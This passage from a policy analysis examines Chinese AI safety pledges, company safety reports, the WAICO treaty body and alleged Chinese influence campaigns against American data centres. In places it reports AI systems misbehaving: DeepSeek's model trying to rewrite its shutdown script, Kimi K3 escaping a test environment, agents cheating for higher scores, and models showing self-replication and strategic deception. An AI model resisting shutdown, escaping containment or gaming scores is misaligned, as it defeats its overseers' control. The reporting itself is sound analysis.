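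Singer's account also supports part of the objection. He attributes the missing thresholds to the government's wish to use AI for growth and to avoid any reminder of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If he is right, the firms left out the promise that would have constrained them most because the government would not have welcomed it. The two writers then disagree mainly about whether "testing" in the remaining clauses means looking for weapons knowledge or for remarks about Taiwan. Readers can settle that from the test results that companies publish, but not from the wording of the clauses.

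### What the companies published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu had by then missed its own deadline for publishing one by ten months. Six of the 16 original Seoul signatories are missing from the list, including IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral, so Chinese companies were not alone in breaking this promise. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, apparently including some from China, but AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

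DeepSeek's record was harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that the company had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. AI Frontiers also reported that DeepSeek was missing from the July 2025 round of commitments. That absence may mean little, since DeepSeek and other companies had reportedly just described how they were carrying out the first round. The unpublished tests are more interesting, because a company that wanted only to look responsible would have published something and might not have bothered with the tests.

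In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, did publish a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. It comes much closer to the Seoul commitments than the industry pledge does. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before its developers go further, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release. A model crosses one of the biology red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers are supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

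The two organisations published their first results, covering 18 models, alongside the framework. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached it for self-replication and strategic deception, and most models reached it for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. The British institute tests for much the same risks, and none of them concerns core socialist values. But the laboratory couldn't make other developers follow its example.

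Chinese companies appear to have released most of their models without a safety report. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, evidently Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them, about 31 releases.

Then several companies changed course within a few weeks. In early November Tencent launched its Hy4 model and promised to release a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, along with the weights (Tencent, 2026). The card ran to 81 pages, and Thorbecke reports that it made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. According to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026), Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make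 the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

DeepSeek followed on 26 November with Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which it had commissioned and paid for. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that its fee did not depend on them. One embarrassing finding, reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), was that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time with DeepSeek's filters off and 12 per cent with them on.

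A week later DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which refers to the red-line categories in the second version of the Shanghai framework. The framework therefore has some influence on a leading developer. Concordia AI helped to write the framework and then judged DeepSeek's model, so its assessment was not fully independent, though an assessment by DeepSeek itself would have been less so.

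The DeepSeek documents are fairly good evidence that someone at the company takes loss of control seriously. An insincere company could have chosen a more favorable test setup or left the results unpublished, as DeepSeek had apparently done before. A commercial motive could also explain the documents. Both use the phrase "systemic risk", the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Zhang and colleagues explain that EU law places binding duties on the providers of such models, who can meet them by following a code that calls for a written safety framework. If DeepSeek wants European customers, it has a reason to produce these papers whatever its managers believe, though the tests would be just as useful.

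The new documents make Singer's reading of the pledge look more plausible in December 2026 than it did when Colville attacked it. If Chinese companies understood safety testing only as the CAC does, Tencent and DeepSeek would have had no reason to pay outsiders to look for frontier risks. Huawei's model shows that the political meaning of safety also persists, and a company can test for both kinds.

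### How Chinese and American developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation chaired by Max Tegmark, grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises the July 2026 grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral failed, so China, the United States and Europe each had one failing company. On these grades, the best American companies are ahead of DeepSeek but not doing well, and xAI is no better than DeepSeek.

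A panel that grades companies from outside has difficulty telling a careless company from a secretive one, so DeepSeek's grade probably reflects its lack of disclosure as well as its safeguards. The panel gave that grade four months before DeepSeek published its assessment.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models crossed specified danger thresholds. The Chinese text contained no promise to stop, which was its largest difference from the Seoul text. American developers have since moved towards the Chinese position.

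Comparisons of what the models can do are more exact. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One benchmark measured how far a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent. At the hardest level Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, while the strongest American model completed 20 on average.

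The two institutes also used a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American model, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the assessment came out.

These numbers measure how dangerous the models are, not how careful their developers are. They partly excuse Chinese developers, since a weaker model needs fewer safeguards. But a model that can occasionally take over a small, poorly defended network already warrants a safety report, particularly when anyone can download it.

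### The response to the Kimi K3 incident

In August 2026 Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British test environment during a trial by Frontier Security, a US company. In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), Frontier Security's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". That description is hard to reconcile with the July scores, although a weak hacking tool with no guardrails can still do harm.

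Moonshot staff told reporters that the company would not comment, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily. A spokesperson for the British institute called Frontier Security's account inaccurate and irresponsible, and said Frontier Security had set up the institute's open-source software wrongly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

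No Chinese regulator appears to have commented in public. American politicians had been much more vocal about similar incidents at home. In the House of Representatives, 29 members pressed OpenAI to explain how it monitored its agents, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to Beijing, because the American models, unlike Kimi K3, had entered other organisations' systems. Chinese officials had evidently noticed the general problem, since TC260 included such break-outs in its September framework. The CAC could also have questioned Moonshot privately without outsiders knowing.

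Moonshot's engineers knew of the danger, despite the company's silence. In a technical report published about ten days before the incident, they warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat to earn a higher score. They also described building stronger isolation after agents in early experiments repeatedly crashed their host systems. Moonshot later reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. That meant giving up some performance, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement in August would have been, though Moonshot may also have been worried about foreign customers.

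### Why disclosure was so thin

The sudden change in late 2026 helps to test the explanations for the years of near silence, and the easiest to check is scarce computing power. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than American ones, and chips running safety tests can't be used for training. But the shortage had not eased by the time the companies began to publish. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes them in late November as hit hard by export controls, with models that may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, and publishing existing results takes almost none. Scarcity may explain why Chinese companies do less safety research, but not why DeepSeek kept its test results to itself or why Huawei could find 1,000 chips to make a model politically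 safer.

Indifference fits the 3.6 per cent figure. It also fits what contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, that companies mostly did not make loss of control a priority. It fits DeepSeek's private tests and Moonshot's engineering less well. A milder form of indifference seems more likely, in which some engineers cared but managers saw no benefit in a report that no regulator required and few customers requested.

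Fear of regulators would produce this combination of private testing and public silence. Chinese rules require companies to assess their models before release and to report incidents, so officials may receive information that the public never sees. A company that announced its model resisted shutdown would be making a damaging admission to the agency that decides whether the model can launch. This explanation also fits the timing of the change. In September, TC260 listed deception and resistance to shutdown among the known faults of existing models, so a company could then admit to them without seeming uniquely reckless. Officials had also announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, which gave companies a reason to show that they could manage the problem themselves.

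This evidence is all circumstantial. No Chinese executive seems to have said publicly that fear of the CAC kept a company from publishing a safety report, and an executive would be unlikely to say so. Foreign pressure and European law could also explain the timing.

In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, suggested instead that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they believe the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and security, and that Chinese companies "can piggyback on that work".

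The way Chinese testers work gives this some support. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British institute's software, and its framework prescribes foreign benchmarks for biological risk. A country some months behind can sincerely care about safety and still wait for others to discover which tests matter, then copy them with less effort.

But Chinese companies can copy only part of the work. They can learn a method for detecting deception from a published paper, though the results of applying it to GPT-6 reveal very little about DeepSeek V4. Many American safeguards are also filters and monitoring systems that run on the developer's own servers, so they do not cover copies of a model that others run from its published weights. Chorzempa's suggestion is therefore a good explanation of why Chinese companies do little original safety research, but it does not adequately explain why they publish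 so few results about their own models.

The plan to piggyback will become riskier if Chinese companies achieve what they want, because a company that catches up no longer has a leader to copy. Chorzempa thinks they are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said recently that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep every country safe, which at least suggests that he doesn't expect American laboratories to solve the problem and share the solution.

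### Open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes their safety promises harder to keep because, as TC260 admits, they cannot repair every copy. DeepSeek's filters are part of its own service and do not come with the weights, so its 40 per cent figure is more relevant to an open model than its 12 per cent figure.

Openness also has defensive benefits. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times. Chinese developers have an obvious commercial interest in making this argument for open models, but it was correct in this case.

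ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's December policy will require a second approval before the company publishes the weights of a model already approved for its own service. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with the leading closed models, presumably to estimate how much danger a release would add to what people can already obtain.

Comparing a new model's danger with that of models already available is sensible, but the standard can drift. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the strongest one available, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total increase can be large even if no company takes a large step. A fixed red line would prevent this. Whether DeepSeek's red lines will do so depends on how the company applies them when a model comes close, which has not yet been tested in public.

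Other companies have changed what they release. Zhipu conducted security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed also makes it easier to charge for, so that decision is weak evidence of a safety motive. Tencent left cybersecurity material out of its training data, which is stronger evidence. Users can remove an open model's refusals much more easily than they can teach it the missing material, and the omission probably makes the model worse at legitimate security work.

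The state's most direct intervention so far, a set of export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, is less demanding. The controls would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

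These exemptions still let a foreign criminal download a Chinese model or log in to one, which are the two easiest ways to use it. Preventing misuse is therefore unlikely to be the draft's main purpose. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep valuable technology in China and gain leverage in bargaining over American chip controls. The exemption for public technology exists partly because no ministry can retrieve files that are already on thousands of foreign computers.

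The simplified licence is more revealing, because it applies to unreleased models, which a company could still withhold. The ministry could make that licence conditional on a test for dangerous capabilities, much as DeepSeek now requires a separate approval for open weights. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

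## The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A treaty can constrain a government more than a framework or a company pledge can, because the other members can object if the government breaks a promise. But WAICO's members seem to have promised almost nothing about dangerous models, so they would have little basis for objecting to how another member handles them.

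### From principles to a treaty

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was a list of principles, including keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a greater say. It also supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The UN had founded no such institution by 26 July 2025, when, according to CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, Beijing proposed a new organisation. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Any willing government could join.

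Xi promoted the plan at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in South Korea that November. Donald Trump had already left, and Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025) contrasts Xi's call for shared rules with Washington's rejection of international AI regulation. Xi also drew attention to DeepSeek's low-cost models, so he was advertising Chinese AI while asking other countries to help govern AI.

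*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that for almost a year no country formally announced that it would join. In June 2026, the government said at a press conference on a global governance white paper that it was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing followed a month later.

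China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records, and China was the first member to do so. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that this showed China's "sincere wish and firm commitment" (真诚意愿和坚定承诺) to set up the organisation, Xinhua reported. Few people doubt that China sincerely wants to set it up. China proposed the organisation and will host its headquarters, so it loses nothing by ratifying first, whatever it thinks about runaway AI. Guo also spoke of getting the organisation into operation, so it had apparently not begun its regular work.

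### What the members agreed to

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a body that links communications authorities in post-Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, helping different countries' AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

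A longer Xinhua account, published on 19 July, says the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making procedures and membership, but doesn't name the organs, explain the voting or say who will pay. Members are to act as sovereign equals and build the organisation through consultation, which suggests decisions by broad agreement but is not a voting rule. Funding may matter more than voting. If China pays for most of the staff and programmes, it will have a great deal of influence even if every member has one vote.

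None of these accounts describes any duty to test models, report incidents or limit AI development. Xinhua reassures governments that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development, or affect their cooperation with countries outside the organisation. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for limits that members later consider necessary, but a government that expected to ask for such limits soon would probably not recruit members this way.

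Xinhua also lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The first is for members to help one another build AI skills, through training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries benefit equally. The second is to match suppliers with buyers, spread AI through members' economies and build open-source projects together. The third is to support the UN and its development goals. Safety is one of the organisation's aims but not one of these priorities. The emphasis seems to have shifted since 2025, when Ma said the work would begin with guidelines.

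### Who joined

Stan, citing Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These countries and China make up all 29 founders, so the United States, Britain, France and Germany are not among them. The Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African ones.

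Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. No government seems to have publicly declined to join, but many evidently chose to wait. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

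The list includes several governments on bad terms with Washington, but not all WAICO members are close to China. Vietnam and Brunei have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that deal with both China and the United States. Xinhua's assurance that members may keep working with outsiders probably helped recruit countries like these.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

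The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. He asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (Li, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). He then made four points about open innovation, risk, respect between civilisations and global governance.

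Xi's point about risk combined two quite different concerns. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* that Xi said AI must always remain under human control and, in the same passage, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The shift from human control to trade policy is abrupt in English, but less so in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security. Xi named no country, but he was fairly clearly referring to the United States, which justifies its limits on chip sales to China on national security grounds.

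Beijing also takes a broad view of national security, as security minister Chen Yixin's essay and the commerce ministry's proposed export controls show. Xi therefore seems to object less to broad security claims in general than to American ones.

He also made specific offers to developing countries. China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will set up AI application centres with regional groups that include the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and will give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. According to Ma and Zhang, agencies in more than 40 countries had already used MAZU through cloud services in the previous year, so that part of the offer involves a system already in use abroad. The training offer is modest, since each country would get ten places a year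 if China divided them evenly among 100 countries.

### The case for the diplomatic reading

The diplomatic reading predicts most of this. A government that mainly wanted partners and a role in writing rules would first approach countries with little influence over the existing rules, and most of WAICO's members are developing states. Apart from China, none of the members named in these accounts builds models that compete with the best American ones. If WAICO's chief purpose were to prevent a catastrophe from frontier AI, it would have little to regulate among its members except Chinese models.

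Such a government would also offer its partners things they want, such as access to technology, training and weather warnings. These are useful to a poor country whether or not it worries about superhuman AI. China benefits too, because if WAICO matches suppliers with buyers, many of the suppliers will be Chinese. Ma and Zhang quote the head of SenseTime, a Shanghai AI company, who welcomed Xi's speech and said the firm aimed to bring more of its products to more countries. Shared technical standards could strengthen these ties, because a ministry that has built its systems around Chinese models and standards will find it expensive to switch.

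Finally, the new body gives China a larger audience for its complaint about American restrictions, which Xi voiced openly in his speech. The accounts of the agreement list wider access to AI technology among WAICO's aims, and export controls are meant to deny access. The accounts mention neither chips nor the United States, so a small state that signs up for the aim lends some support to China's position without having to criticise Washington.

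The choice of a new organisation points the same way. In August 2025, a month after China's proposal, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments could have used these to give every country a hearing. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, instead describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. A body in Shanghai gives China a host's influence over staff and agenda that it would not have at the UN. (CnAISDA could not have done this job, since governments cannot join it.)

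The argument is weakest on membership. China said any willing government could join, so the absence of the United States and Western Europe also reflects their own choices. If Beijing had founded WAICO out of fear of catastrophe and Washington had stayed away, the members might have been much the same. The programme is better evidence of China's motives because China proposed the organisation and had more influence over its programme than over who joined.

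### Why others might welcome it anyway

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." His support makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a rival to the UN, but it is weak evidence about China's motives. A secretary-general has good reason to welcome a body that promises to support the UN, partly because he may have more influence over it as a friend than as a critic.

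Guterres was right about the exclusion. The international network of AI safety institutes had only ten members when it first met. In *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), the state newspaper Economic Daily says that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that AI governance is badly fragmented. The first complaint is fair, but founding another organisation is an odd way to reduce fragmentation.

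UN documents describe a similar problem in less partisan language. A UN advisory body devoted a chapter of its 2024 report to gaps in global AI governance. In a July 2025 report on paying for AI skills and infrastructure, the Secretary-General warned that many countries lack the resources and access to design, build or use AI. Without help, they may become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. WAICO could reduce this danger if members learn to adapt open models, but if they mostly buy finished Chinese products, they will remain consumers.

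Members also have their own reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected the country's growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. A country can gain from joining an organisation even if the founder created it for diplomatic advantage.

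WAICO might also take on safety duties later, as happened with the agreements to protect the ozone layer. A 1985 convention committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on the chemicals responsible. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. WAICO could start with its work on technical standards, for instance by agreeing on a common way to report AI agents that exceed their permissions. But the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, was part of the ozone agreements from the beginning. It has the most capable AI models and is not a member of WAICO, so any limits the members agree on would leave out much of the danger.

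### A Chinese account of competing risk stories

Dong Ting, the Tsinghua researcher who wants AI agreements to rest on proof, is unusually frank about the strategic use of warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why scientists and officials keep agreeing at conferences that AI might threaten human survival, then go straight back to competing. Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition.

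Nuclear weapons have effects anyone can measure, such as blast and radiation. Dong argues that AI is different because no one can get everybody to agree on whether its greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something nobody has thought of. Whoever persuades others to accept their definition of the danger gains influence over rules, markets and the direction of research.

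Americans who stress "existential risks" from "frontier models" present Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits their experience in regulating data. Companies also serve their own interests when they favour safety benchmarks that suit their methods. Dong treats China's position, that "AI safety is a global public good", as another such narrative. China argues that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of risk, and Dong writes openly that this position "challenges Western dominance while calling for multipolar governance".

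Dong is a scholar, not an official, so we cannot learn from the essay why Xi founded WAICO. It is still useful evidence because it first appeared in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper. Its editors were evidently not embarrassed to tell foreigners that China's language on AI safety serves a strategic purpose.

However, the essay gives little support to the view that a strategic purpose proves bad faith. Dong says that OpenAI's talk of alignment reflects both real technical problems and the company's own strengths. The same could be true of a government, and hardly anyone in the debate is free of self-interest. Dong also insists that research and practical safeguards remain essential, however people define the risks.

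"Public good" is also an economist's term for something everyone can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, such as clean air. Economists expect countries to provide too little of such goods because each hopes that others will pay. Martin Chorzempa describes Chinese laboratories in a similar way, as leaving the hard safety problems to the Americans. The slogan is a good argument for sharing the results of safety research, but it does not commit China to fund that research.

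Parts of the essay are also out of date. Dong called AI "a blank canvas" in September 2025. Since then, testers have measured how often DeepSeek's model tries to rewrite its shutdown script and how far Kimi K3 gets through a simulated cyberattack. These measurements don't settle which danger is greatest, but they make it harder for each government to decide that for itself.

Dong proposes "competitive governance laboratories" instead of a single global agreement, so that different systems of rules are tested in practice. WAICO could be one of these laboratories. This approach is sensible for hiring software or medical records, where a country that chooses bad rules mostly harms its own people and others can learn from the mistake. It works much worse for catastrophic risks, because a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders before anyone could compare how well the rules had worked.

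### The missing duties

WAICO's aims include AI that is "safe", which could mean anything from reliable chatbots to the survival of humanity. The accounts of the agreement do not mention catastrophic risk or repeat Xi's words about keeping AI always under human control. Wording that 29 governments can all accept tends to be bland, so the vagueness is not evidence that Chinese leaders are unconcerned. The absence of duties is more informative, though some missing duties matter more than others.

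A duty to test the most powerful models would have fallen almost entirely on China, since the other founders have few or no such models. China therefore cannot blame reluctant partners for the lack of one. Accepting the duty would have constrained Beijing, because a breach would have embarrassed it in front of the governments whose support it wanted. But the duty would also have restricted Chinese companies but not American ones, and even a sincere government might have refused that, so its absence is only slight evidence against sincere concern.

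The members apparently took on no duty to report incidents, which is harder to explain. Any country that uses AI agents can have an accident with one, so the duty would have applied to every member. A short confidential report takes little work and does not slow research. Chinese companies already have to report incidents to their own regulators, so officials in Beijing are familiar with the idea. Fear that a rival would exploit the information is also a weaker excuse when the rival is not a member.

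WAICO's support for open-source AI is a related problem, since many of its members are probably poorly equipped to test the models they download. If China were mainly worried about catastrophe, it might have promised help with checking models for dangerous abilities as well as wider access. The training places could still be used for this, but Li's account of the speech does not mention safety testing.

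The agreement is much better evidence about what China wanted from this organisation than about what its leaders fear. China's foreign ministry, whose job is to win partners, signed and promotes it. When Guo described WAICO's future work in November, he spoke of practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries, and did not mention dangerous AI. But TC260's September framework gave WAICO a role, so the people who write China's warnings may hope to use the organisation.

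## Claims that Beijing wants American AI slowed

Neither WAICO's founding agreement nor TC260's framework calls for American companies to slow down, but some American politicians and investors suspect that Beijing encourages fear of AI to hold the United States back. Evidence for part of this suspicion emerged in 2026, when OpenAI and the social network X each reported covert accounts, probably Chinese, that criticised American data centres.

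### The argument and its premises

The argument that Beijing wants to slow American AI has three premises: a country that is behind in AI benefits when the leader pauses, it gives up little by professing restraint, and talk about AI's dangers strengthens opposition to AI in the leading country. If all three are true, even a government with no fear of AI has a motive to warn about it, but that doesn't establish whether Beijing has acted on that motive.

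How much China would gain depends on who pauses. If American laboratories are nine months ahead and stop for six months while Chinese ones carry on at the same pace, the American lead falls to three months. If both sides stop, the lead stays at nine months and China has agreed to remain behind. A government that only wanted to catch up would want a one-sided pause and dislike a mutual one, unless it expected to cheat. Even a one-sided pause would close the gap by less than six months, because Chinese companies learn from American research and would have less to copy.

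*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a top priority for the Party's technology planners, partly because success would close the gap with American firms. If Johnson is right, Beijing has equally strong motives to want American AI slowed and to avoid slowing its own.

As the gap narrows, Beijing has more reason to want an American pause. If the American lead were only four months, the same six-month pause would put China two months ahead. But professing restraint also becomes riskier for China. A country far behind can praise limits on the most powerful models because it has no such models, and it can present its weakness as prudence. Once its own models approach the limit, other governments can ask it to comply.

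A government that calls for restraint purely as a tactic should therefore do so less as it catches up. There has been no clean test of this prediction. Official Chinese warnings grew stronger between 2024 and 2026, but in late November 2026 Chinese models were still at risk of falling up to nine months behind.

Speeches about restraint require little sacrifice from Beijing, though warnings to Chinese regulators could require more. Beijing has also professed less restraint than the argument assumes. TC260 calls innovation "the first priority", the State Council has set steep adoption targets, and in September 2026 the foreign ministry publicly rejected an American executive's call for a slowdown. If Beijing hoped to persuade Americans to slow down, it would presumably try harder to hide its own push to move quickly.

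Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, defends the premise about American opinion. The Daily Wire's *No Kings Network Exposed as Major Force Behind Data Center Flock Opposition* quotes him on foreign influence campaigns, "They need Americans to argue for the outcomes Beijing wants." That is plausible, but a visible Chinese endorsement can also discredit a cause. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" that Americans invoke against slowing down. If so, open safety talk by Chinese officials is a poor way to strengthen American opposition, and a government with that aim would do better to conceal its involvement.

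### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts that the company thinks likely originated in China. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

OpenAI called one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and asked for short English comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The material was based on a real regional newspaper story, and the accounts that posted it on X linked to genuine news reports.

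The operators also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. In one, they described how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform closed some. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. Data centres were evidently one of several assignments, since the same team also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

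The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump and never Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army" (水军), a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The operators' prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. The cluster also seemed connected to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

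OpenAI does not say how many people saw the posts. It put the activity in Category One, the lowest level on a scale for influence operations, because the posts stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Most drew little or no visible response. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. The company had apparently never seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data centre debate before.

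The evidence that the accounts came from China is fairly good. The link to provincial governments is less certain, since outsiders cannot inspect most of the material behind it. OpenAI presents no evidence that the central government ordered either campaign. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, nonetheless refers to "operators working on behalf of Beijing", though its next paragraph mentions the provincial clients. The distinction does not clear the Chinese state of blame, since provincial governments are part of it. But a provincial official who buys posts in bulk may be filling an order for anti-American content without considering AI strategy.

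OpenAI's best reason for suspecting a larger purpose is a precedent from 2022, when a covert pro-Chinese network attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. China's five-year plan had already named high-end rare earth materials as a priority, and the attacks on OpenAI followed a Party meeting that gave AI similar prominence. The two cases suggest a pattern, but Chinese five-year plans name so many industries that the overlap may be a coincidence.

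OpenAI has an interest here, since it needs data centres and was itself a target. Its finding that the posts hardly reached anyone is more credible because reporting a larger threat would have served the company better.

In August, X said it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. If slowing American AI were a leading aim of China's covert propaganda, one would expect a larger share. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres, so X had no commercial reason to play the number down.

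### Twenty-one campaigns and $23.6 billion

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (May 2026) makes a much larger allegation. It blames the campaign against American data centres on foreign state media, European billionaires, and a network of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai.

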